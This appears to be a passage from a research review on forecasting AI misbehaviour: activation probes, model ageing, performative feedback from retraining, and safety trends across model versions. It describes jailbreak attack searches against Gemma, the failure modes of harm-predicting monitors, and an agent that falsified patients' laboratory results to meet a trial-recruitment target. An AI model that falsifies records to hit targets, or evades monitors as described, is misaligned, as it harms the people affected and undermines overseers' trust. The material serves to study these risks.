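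Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, doubts that such a reduced model can describe a whole system. He told Live Science that it was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". Johnson and Huo had addressed part of this objection with a simulation that added the other standard components of a layer. In 40 of 50 runs the output tipped at step 5, compared with step 4 under the formula for attention alone. But the simulated layer had untrained weights, so the result does not show how the components of a trained model interact.

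Xing also objects that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, and that the tests used only old, basic models. Johnson replies, also in Live Science, that the open models have the same mechanical blueprint as the latest systems and that some of the tests used models with billions of parameters. Only one of the seven models, Pythia-12B, is that large. Johnson and Huo argue that safety training moves B and D. In principle it could move them far enough apart that an answer never tips, but the competition between dot products would remain, and a new topic or a hostile prompt could make answers tip again.

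Johnson and Huo could not test ChatGPT or Claude directly because outsiders have no access to the models' activations, Nautilus reports. They instead cite studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies to high-risk prompts. The harmful share varied by topic, which fits the formula but also many other explanations. A stronger test is already possible because several developers have published the weights of safety-trained chat models.

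#### The corpus of 207,443 exchanges

Johnson and Huo also claim that a collection of real conversations confirmed their predictions. The collection contains 207,443 chatbot turns, which the abstract of the May preprint wrongly describes as exchanges between humans and AI. The turns come from 3,278 conversations with only 19 people, all of whom had reported psychological harm. Researchers at Stanford University collected the conversations and labelled the messages.

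In a regression on those labels, a chatbot turn was more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's previous message had been (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo argue that these results rule out explanations in which long conversations wear down a model's safeguards or in which only the latest message matters.

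The regression shows that undesirable content tends to follow undesirable content, which would also happen if a distressed user kept returning to the same delusion. It does not test the formula, because it uses no activations and does not calculate n*. Every participant had reported harm, so the data cannot show how often a warning would be a false alarm in ordinary use. Johnson and Huo say they published the predictions in April 2025, eleven months before the corpus appeared. The main text of that preprint contains the formula for a single response but not these predictions about multi-turn conversations.

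### Probes that act before the first word

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. They then fit a classifier that predicts the labels from these activations. The simplest kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w and b are fitted values, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

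The tipping-point formula's "immediate or delayed" forecast depends on whether the dot product of the current text with D − B is above zero. This makes it a probe with w = D − B and b = 0, though its w comes from twelve phrases rather than from training. Unlike a probe, the formula also estimates when a delayed shift will come, but this is the part of the formula with the least evidence behind it.

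More recent models provide better evidence for probes. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained logistic regressions on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families. AUROC was above 0.9 in every family, including on held-out data. The most informative layers differed between families, so the researchers combined the risk scores from several layers.

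A high AUROC may still overstate how well such a probe predicts replies. Recognising a harmful request is easier than predicting a harmful reply, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests. Before any further training, the five models in *Learning to Stay Safe* gave harmful replies to between 0.3% and 9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. If a probe flagged all of those requests as likely to get a harmful reply, more than nine in ten of its predictions would be wrong. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, has this limitation because its labels describe the prompts rather than the replies.

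*ForeSight* (2026) instead trains its predictor on the model's replies. The model writes a complete reply to each prompt, and an external evaluator labels the reply as harmful or harmless. The predictor must predict that label from the activations just after the first generated token. The prediction comes one token later than one made before the reply begins, but it predicts whether the reply itself will be harmful.

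False alarms are the other practical difficulty. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An alarm threshold chosen on one dataset also did not work on another, so an operator would have to reset it using prompts from its own users.

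### What retraining changes

All the quantities in the formula come from one set of weights, and n* can be very sensitive to them. If retraining changed only B·D in the worked example, a 10% increase would move the tipping point from four desirable items to two, and a 10% decrease would mean that the answer never tipped. Johnson and Huo also found that the formula gave wrong predictions when they used vectors from the first layer, so it depends on structure that training builds in later layers. After retraining, an operator would have to run the twelve phrases through the new model and recalculate B and D, which takes little computation.

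A probe that predicts harmful replies takes more work to update, because retraining can change the correct labels as well as the activations. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 300 harmful examples without any safeguard, its rate of harmful replies on the benchmark rose from 0.3% to 97%. Prompts labelled "harmless" because the old model refused them would now usually be mislabelled. The operator would have to collect new replies, label them and refit the probe. Probes for harmful requests may need less work, because some still rank prompts well on a successor model.

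## Does failure grow steadily as a deployed system ages?

A deployed system may run for years, and if its failures grow steadily, an operator can extend the trend and plan repairs before the failure rate becomes unacceptable. Researchers have followed predictive models, hospital software and language-model agents for long enough to test whether this happens. Some of these systems declined smoothly. Others failed suddenly after a long stable period, or became less predictable while their typical error hardly changed. Retraining did not always restore them.

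### Steady decay over the steps of a task

Failure comes closest to growing steadily over the steps of a single task, where one wrong step often ruins the result. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability r, an agent completes a task of H steps with probability r^H. The chance of success therefore decays geometrically, with each extra step multiplying it by r. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

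The horizon in this calculation is the length of the task, not calendar time. An agent that completes 37% of its 100-step tasks in March will also complete 37% in December, as long as the agent and the tasks stay the same.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on 10,664 runs by nine language models. The tasks were synthetic, so software could check every answer exactly. They included keeping track of account balances and following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Mittal compared three shapes for the fall in success: geometric decay, a straight line and a cliff. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

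The best of three shapes can still forecast badly. In the search-tool task, squaring a model's success rate at 8 steps gives the geometric forecast for 16 steps. These are the results for the four models that did best at 4 steps:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, forecast | 16 steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
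| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The forecast was far too high for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per figure. Chance could explain the gap for DeepSeek-V3, but probably not the two larger gaps. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may stay reliable for longer.

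Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so even a constant chance of a first mistake would leave more runs off course over time. The drop therefore does not prove that agents become more error-prone during a run.

An average r can also be misleading. Mittal reports a mean r of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero, so the projections do not follow from the stated formula. Averaging over models that differ widely in reliability could produce such figures, because the reliable models keep the average up long after the others have failed.

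### Ageing over calendar time

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports an early systematic test of how models age over calendar time. The researchers tested four standard types of predictive model, from linear regression to a small neural network, on each of 32 datasets, making 128 combinations. The models predicted the next day's weather in Basel, delays to hospital examinations, delays to flights from US airports, and the next day's share prices. The researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first.

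They defined a model's age as the time since its last training. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it d days later. The relative error at age d is

E(d) = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means that its squared error has doubled.

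Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the pairs, but they do not state how large a rise counted as degradation. They describe three main patterns.

- Gradual. The relative error rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back for a while.
- Explosive. The model stays accurate for a long time and then deteriorates quickly. One neural network did so after about a year, while a linear model on the same data remained accurate.
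- Increasingly unpredictable. The typical error changes little, but the gap between good and bad outcomes widens.

A trend line suits only the gradual pattern. In the explosive pattern, a forecaster who fits a line to the first year sees almost no slope and predicts another good year. Watching the data would not have helped either, because there was no particular change in them when the neural network began to fail.

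Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for flight and hospital delays, where the data showed no visible seasonal pattern. A line fitted to six months of rising error would predict a further rise just as the error was about to fall. Training the weather network on three months of data instead of a full year made its error cycle stronger and the peaks higher.

#### Why the average can look calm

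Suppose an operator tracks five copies of a forecasting model, each trained on a different date, and divides each copy's current squared error by its original squared error. After one month the ratios are 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. After 18 months they are 0.4, 0.7, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1 both times, so a chart of the median shows a flat line, even though the squared error of two of the five copies has at least doubled.

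The mean would have risen from 1 to 1.62 in this example, but it can also stay flat. If half of the models improve to 0.2 and the other half worsen to 1.8, the mean is still 1. Averages describe a group of deployments, but a hospital or an airline usually runs only one, which may be one that got worse. Vela and colleagues therefore plotted the 25th and 75th percentiles next to the median. They also calculated the probability that a model of a given age keeps its relative error below 2. That probability fell with age and was not always high even for young models.

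A trend line also needs an uncertainty interval that widens as the system ages. How fast it widens depends on how the changes accumulate (see "How fast does uncertainty grow as the forecast reaches further ahead?").

These simulations used historical data and much simpler models than a chatbot, and they measured squared error rather than a misbehaviour rate. They show that a model's error can change abruptly after a smooth period, even when the data look steady, but not how often language models follow each pattern.

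### Four hospital systems in use

Evidence from real deployments is scarcer. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during the study.

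Kopanitsa measured how well each system ranked patients, using AUROC, and how well its predicted risks matched actual outcomes, using the calibration slope. The slope relates predicted to actual risk on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later | Slope before release | First 6 months | Later |
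|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems declined gradually, but the two measures declined at different times. In the first six months, systems A and B ranked patients almost as well as before (measured by AUROC), while their stated risks were already becoming less accurate. An operator who extended the early AUROC trend would have underestimated the problems to come.

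The drift in calibration was large enough to matter. System A also had a calibration intercept of −0.36 in the later period, so it overstated risk overall. If the slope and the intercept describe the same line, a patient it scored at 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%. A hospital that sends a team to every patient above a fixed threshold would then send it too often. The confidence intervals for the calibration estimates also widened during deployment.

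The share of missing inputs and the delay before data reached the system changed before calibration did or at the same time. Hospital staff can see both immediately, whereas the outcomes needed to check a prediction took from one day to eight weeks to arrive. Both were also more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients' demographics were. These associations may not be causal, since any two quantities that drift over the same months tend to correlate.

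The choice of systems may also partly explain why the declines were gradual. Kopanitsa excluded any system that the hospital had retrained or given new thresholds. Staff are most likely to intervene after a sudden failure, so this rule could have removed the abrupt declines.

### Agents that age with frozen weights

A language-model agent can change even if nobody changes its weights or surroundings. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, such as a summary of past work or a searchable store of old conversations, and every session adds to it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test, AgingBench, to measure how reliability changes as the memory grows. In more than 400 runs, they simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions with ten memory designs and six models. They distinguish four ways an agent ages.

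- Compression. The agent shortens its notes and drops a detail that a later question needs.
- Interference. Similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one.
- Revision. A fact changes, but the agent answers with the old version.
- Maintenance. An operator replaces the model that manages the memory, or moves the stored data, and facts go missing.

Compression and interference get worse as history accumulates, so a trend may describe them fairly well. Revision and maintenance failures follow particular events, and a trend doesn't show when those events will happen.

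The kind of ageing depended on how the memory was designed. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory that stored all past text lost no facts. But between sessions 8 and 50, the agent's accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points, because its searches increasingly returned similar entries instead of the right one. A memory that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the facts by session 50.

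Some declines began only past a threshold. The agent that searched stored text handled revised facts until the old versions outnumbered the entries that a search returned. If a search returns five entries and ranks every version of a fact above other text, the current value is sure to appear while there are five versions or fewer. From the sixth version on, it can be left out, so a record of the first five would show no decline to extrapolate.

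Replacing an agent's model, even with a better one, could do more damage than 20 sessions of ordinary use. In one design that regularly rewrote its notes, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points by session 50, because the newer model kept fewer facts when it rewrote the notes. Designs that stored the original text were almost unaffected.

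These failures are hard to see in the replies because agents rarely admitted that they lacked a fact and more often gave a plausible wrong one. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks, such as drafting an email that depended on a remembered detail, accuracy fell further and most of the faulty drafts still looked complete. The benchmark measures forgetting, not malicious behaviour, but forgetting a food allergy or an instruction never to delete a folder can cause harm.

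### When retraining does not restore performance

Retraining on recent data resets a model's age to zero, but it does not reset the error when the deployed model has distorted that data. The simplest forecast, that error resets along with age, is wrong in such cases.

*Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A model predicts which computers are about to fail, so that engineers can move customers' work to other machines. The researchers divided 35 days of data into five one-week phases. They trained the model on the first phase, then retrained it at the start of each later phase on data from the phase before.

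They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the model catches. A perfect model scores 100%. The score fell from 78.2% in the second phase to 57.5% in the fifth, despite weekly retraining. It also fell over longer periods on two public sets of hard-disk records, by 8.3 percentage points on Backblaze's and 13.8 on Alibaba's. The Alibaba score did not fall steadily from phase to phase.

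Li and colleagues trace the decline to the engineers' response to the alarms. Suppose the model flags 100 machines, of which 60 would have failed. The engineers move the work off all 100, which changes the state of the machines, so nobody can find out which 60 alarms were right. If the training data count all 100 as failures, 40 of those labels are wrong. The retrained model then flags more healthy machines, which adds more wrong labels to the next round of training.

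Changes in hardware and workload may have contributed, since each retrained model still had to predict a later week. Li and colleagues argue that these changes were not the main cause, because the training data were always the most recent available. They designed a training method that treats each unverified alarm as possibly right and possibly wrong, which raised the F1 score by 4 to 5 percentage points over the best alternative, and by 5.1 points on Azure. This supports their explanation, although the gain is much smaller than the fall of about 21 points.

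A chatbot monitor can create the same gap. If software ends every conversation the monitor flags, nobody learns which ones would have turned harmful, and a monitor retrained on its own alarms will repeat its mistakes. In security, attackers can add another kind of feedback by testing new malware against the current detector, so even a regularly retrained detector faces files designed to evade it, as Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) note in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*.

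### A theory of retraining with feedback

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of this feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they may default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use the model. At each retraining, the developer chooses the next model, θ(t+1), to have the smallest average loss on data from D(θ(t)). The question is whether the models eventually reach a stable point, where retraining returns the same model.

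The answer depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so when γ is large, the best model moves less as the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks with each round and retraining converges to a single stable point.

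Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and 1 when it predicts less. This could describe a failure that engineers always prevent if they expect it and never prevent otherwise. A model that predicts 1 produces data that are all zeros, so the retrained model predicts 0. That model produces data that are all ones, so the next model predicts 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

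### The one-dimensional case

A single number is enough to show the main possibilities. Suppose an operator forecasts how many incidents its staff will record each week. With a forecast of zero, they would record μ incidents. Each incident added to the forecast changes the record by ε. A positive ε could arise because a higher forecast leads the operator to hire more reviewers, who find more incidents. A negative ε could arise because a higher forecast leads to more precautions. If the operator always takes the latest record as the next forecast, then

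θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t).

At a stable point θ*, the forecast equals the record, so θ* = μ + εθ* and θ* = μ/(1 − ε). Subtracting this equation from the one above shows that each retraining multiplies the difference between the forecast and the stable point by ε. After t rounds, the difference is ε^t times its starting value. It shrinks to zero if |ε| is below 1. Otherwise the forecasts do not settle, unless they start exactly at a stable point.

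With μ = 20 and a first forecast of zero, the next four forecasts are:

| ε | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 38 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 44 | 72.8 | 107.4 | never |
| −0.5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| −1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | never |

A trend line would fit most of these rows badly. The forecasts for ε = 0.9 and ε = 1.2 start out fairly similar, but by the tenth retraining they reach about 130 and 519, and only the first levels off. The final level is also very sensitive to ε near ε = 1, where raising ε from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 200 to 400.

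A stable forecast can still be a bad one. With ε = 0.5 the operator forecasts 40 incidents and records 40, so its forecasts look perfect, but half of the recorded incidents are there only because of the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues make a related point with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Retraining leads to the stable value μ/(1 − ε), but the value with the smallest prediction error is μ/(1 − 2ε). The second value makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A system can likewise reduce its error by making people's behaviour more predictable, without modelling it any better. The two values are close when the feedback is weak.

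### What researchers have added since 2020

Later work has mostly relaxed the condition for convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from the last two versions, instead of only the latest, can converge under feedback about 15% stronger by the paper's measure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the developer retrains repeatedly and then picks at random among the models so far, the result approaches stability with a limited amount of data, however the data respond to the model. This guarantee still requires a loss with enough curvature.

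Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes the forecasts settle, however strong the feedback is. With a penalty δ, the one-dimensional rule becomes θ(t+1) = (μ + εθ(t))/(1 + δ), which settles whenever |ε| is below 1 + δ. In the row with ε = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 makes the forecasts settle at 66.7. But a forecast of 66.7 leads to a record of 20 + 1.2 × 66.7 = 100 incidents, so the stable forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5. Hardt's claim is therefore about rankings. If the same feedback applies to every item, the items end up ranked by underlying quality, even though the predicted amounts are wrong.

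Hardt also shows how to use two consecutive updates to measure the feedback. In the row with ε = 0.5, the forecast rises by 20 and then by 10, so ε = 10/20. The operator can then calculate the stable point, 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40, without waiting for further rounds.

This shortcut forecasts the effect of retraining, and it fails if anything else changes in the meantime. Suppose μ rises from 20 to 25 between the two updates because the system has new users. The second forecast is 35 instead of 30. The ratio of the two changes becomes 15/20, or 0.75, so the shortcut predicts a stable point of 80, although the true one is now 50. Testing on existing users may not reveal the problem. In the worst case that Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Performative Learning Theory*, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

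#### Language models trained on their own output

Feedback also arises when developers train a language model on text that earlier versions wrote. Hardt analyses the case where each new training set mixes fresh human text with output from the latest model. If a tenth of the text is fresh, each retraining closes a tenth of the gap between the model and the human text, so the gap halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to it, with a tenth of each addition fresh, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the model has already been through.

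These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the errors that accumulate when a model learns from finite samples of its own text. They also describe how closely a model imitates its human data, which may contain harmful behaviour.

The original convergence theorem does not cover large language models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of the model's weights, which is not true of large neural networks. The theory also assumes that every round repeats the same procedure. Developers of language models often change the data, the training method and the size of the model between releases, so the effect of one retraining may be a poor predictor of the effect of the next. The only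 way to check whether harm still follows a trend across releases is to examine their records (see "Does harmful behaviour follow a trend from one model version to the next?").

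## Does harmful behaviour follow a trend from one model version to the next?

Once a developer has released several versions of a model, a forecaster can try to predict the next version's misbehaviour rate from the earlier ones. The rates are comparable only if they come from the same test, so several research groups have run fixed tests on successive versions. In some of these tests, newer models did better on average, but individual updates often made the results worse.

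### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured how easily an attacker could get harmful answers from four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. For each model, a program wrote attack prompts, altered and combined them over 200 rounds, and kept the most effective prompt of each kind. The attack success rate is the share of the kept prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by another language model. Mitra ran the search three times per model, with a different random seed each time.

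The average rates were 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. A forecaster who knew only the first three rates could extend the 14.7-percentage-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 in a straight line and predict 48.4% for Gemma 4. A persistence forecast would repeat Gemma 3's rate of 33.7%. The table also shows both forecasts for Gemma 3, made from the earlier rates, with multiplicative errors in brackets.

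| Method | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last two versions | 16.7% (2.0) | 48.4% (3.9) |
| Persistence | 19.0% (1.8) | 33.7% (2.7) |
| Average of all earlier versions | 20.2% (1.7) | 24.7% (2.0) |
| Measured | 33.7% | 12.3% |

The straight line had the wrong direction both times. The plain average did best, but two forecasts are too few to recommend it.

Some of this movement could be noise. The three Gemma 2 runs gave rates from 9.7% to 30.6%. If the forecaster had seen only the highest, the line would have given 36.8% for Gemma 4, still three times the measured rate. Every Gemma 3 run was higher than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run, but three seeds cannot establish statistical significance. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the observed split and its mirror image are two of them, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10.

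More seeds would not remove all the uncertainty, because they vary only the attack search. Nobody knows how much the rate would differ if Google trained the same generation twice. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so generation and size changed together. The judging is another weakness, because a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the first judge had labelled harmful.

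Old attacks were a poor guide to a new version's vulnerability. When Mitra replayed the prompts that the program had developed against Gemma 3, only 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, about a fifth of the rate that a fresh search found. A developer that tests each new version with past attacks may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

The kind of harm also changed greatly between versions, which the overall rate does not show. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% with Gemma 3 to 2% with Gemma 4. Success on misinformation requests rose from 17% with Gemma 2 to 80% with Gemma 3, then fell to 53% with Gemma 4.

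### Agents from nine product families

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent an ordinary task and a performance target that conflicts with a rule, without anyone attacking the model. In one of the 40 scenarios, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 who did not.

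Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive, which gives up to 80 runs per model. Four language models score each run's severity from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as misbehaviour. The researchers tested models from nine product families and their predecessors from 2025. The last column of the table gives the multiplicative error of a persistence forecast.

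| Family | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | 1.6 |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | 3.4 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | 1.1 |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 3.0 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | 1.2 |
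| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | 1.2 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | 1.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | 1.3 |

Misbehaviour fell in five model families and rose in four, but the only changes clearly larger than chance would explain are the rises for Grok and GPT. Average severity, however, clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. With 40 scenarios, the test can miss a change of ten points in either direction.

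Persistence was within a factor of 1.3 for six of the nine families. It did worst for the two with the lowest starting rates. The Claude figure is based on one misbehaving run in the old version and none in the new one, with half a case added to each count. For GPT, the number of misbehaving runs rose from 5 to 17, so a customer who relied on the old version's record would have expected less than a third of the misbehaviour that occurred.

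Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and warn against treating its rates as estimates for real deployments. They also ran every model at temperature zero, which makes it choose its most probable output, so the results don't show how behaviour varies between repeated runs.

### The same prompts, with human raters

Language models judged the answers in both of these studies, but Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human annotators in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half with an image. Four models answered the prompts in a first phase, and their successors answered the same prompts in a second. The annotators, who did not know which model had written each answer, gave 82,256 harmfulness ratings in all.

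| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These attack success rates come from the appendix because the main text gives different first-phase figures, which don't match the changes it reports. The rate rose in two model families and fell in two. For GPT and Qwen, the rates for prompts with images and text-only prompts moved in opposite directions, so a forecast based only on text prompts would have missed most of the change in GPT.

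The study is less precise than its number of ratings suggests, because the ratings came from only seventeen people in the first phase and twelve in the second. If the second group was stricter, it would have raised every newer model's rate of harmful responses, which could explain part of the rises but not the falls. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, and raters counted refusals as harmless, so some of the increase may come from these models trying to answer prompts that their predecessors refused.

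### Security flaws in generated code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) followed seven model families through three successive versions, which allows a better test of trend lines than two versions would. The 32 models, including smaller and cheaper variants, each wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, or 380,800 programs in total. Automatic tests checked whether each program worked and then attacked it to see whether it was secure.

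The main measure is the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and pass the security test. In the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In six of the seven families, it was significantly narrower than in the first version. Google's gap barely changed, because the share of its programs that worked and the share that were also secure rose by about the same amount.

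The published changes are enough to test a forecast for the third version. All figures in the table are percentage-point changes in the gap since the first version. The line forecast assumes that the second update has the same effect as the first.

| Family | Second version | Third version, line forecast | Third version, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −41.0 | −17.5 |
| Google | −6.5 | −13.0 | −2.7 |
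| Z.ai | −1.4 | −2.8 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −2.2 | −9.4 |
| Qwen | +0.5 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | +1.0 | −3.7 |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | +2.0 | −5.6 |

On average, the line was off by 8.7 points. Persistence, which repeats the second version's figure, was off by 4.9 points and was closer than the line in five of the seven families. For OpenAI, the line predicts a gap below zero, which is impossible. The exercise is rough because the versions are not evenly spaced in time and Qwen's second one is a model specialised for code. But it is consistent with the Gemma result that a single change between versions is a poor predictor of the next.

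Some flaws were easier to predict than others. Nearly every model in every version left programs open to log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. For that flaw, predicting no change from one version to the next would have worked very well. Server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into contacting an address the attacker chooses, became rarer in every family.

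Other flaws came back after an earlier model had almost stopped producing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely wrote code with integer overflows (numbers too large for the memory reserved for them), but its successor had the highest rate of any newest model. Some newer flagships also introduced a flaw by replacing a plain text search with a more elaborate one that treated the user's search term as a pattern-matching rule, which an attacker can use to overload the computer. This kind of reversal is hard to predict from past rates because it begins with a change in how the model solves the task.

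### How the field can improve while single versions get worse

The best evidence for a general improvement comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). The study gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or showing a patient's records on the room's television. The models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average, with rates from 6.3% to 98.1%.

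Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one. The correlation was weaker among only proprietary models (−0.403) and only open-weight models (−0.463). The combined correlation is probably stronger because the proprietary models in the sample were much safer and mostly recent.

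The trend was less regular within families. Violation rates fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT, but the trend was weaker or reversed in places for Gemini and Qwen. In the test by Ford and colleagues, however, GPT and Claude were the two families whose rates rose. The two tests covered different versions and different behaviours, and a family can improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another.

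Misbehaviour can fall across the field even if updates often make models worse, as long as the average improvement is small compared with the variation between updates. Suppose each update lowers the misbehaviour rate by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one update in three makes the model worse. The average change over 100 independent updates would still almost certainly be a fall, because its standard error is only 1 point. These numbers are realistic, since the changes in the nine product families above had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average rate for the field can also fall without any family improving, if safer families join later.

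In the hospital data, the trend is little help in predicting the violation rate of a single model. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression that predicts the violation rates of 45 open-weight models from their size and release date. Both helped predict the rate, but the remaining variation had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A 95% interval for a new model would therefore extend roughly 30 points either side of the forecast, so a forecast of 50% would have an interval from 20% to 80%.

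### Changes that the tests did not show

An average over several behaviours can hide a reversal in one of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in conversations with simulated users who needed emotional support. Language models scored nine aspects of the replies from 1 to 10, including advice restraint, which means holding back solutions when the user wants to be heard.

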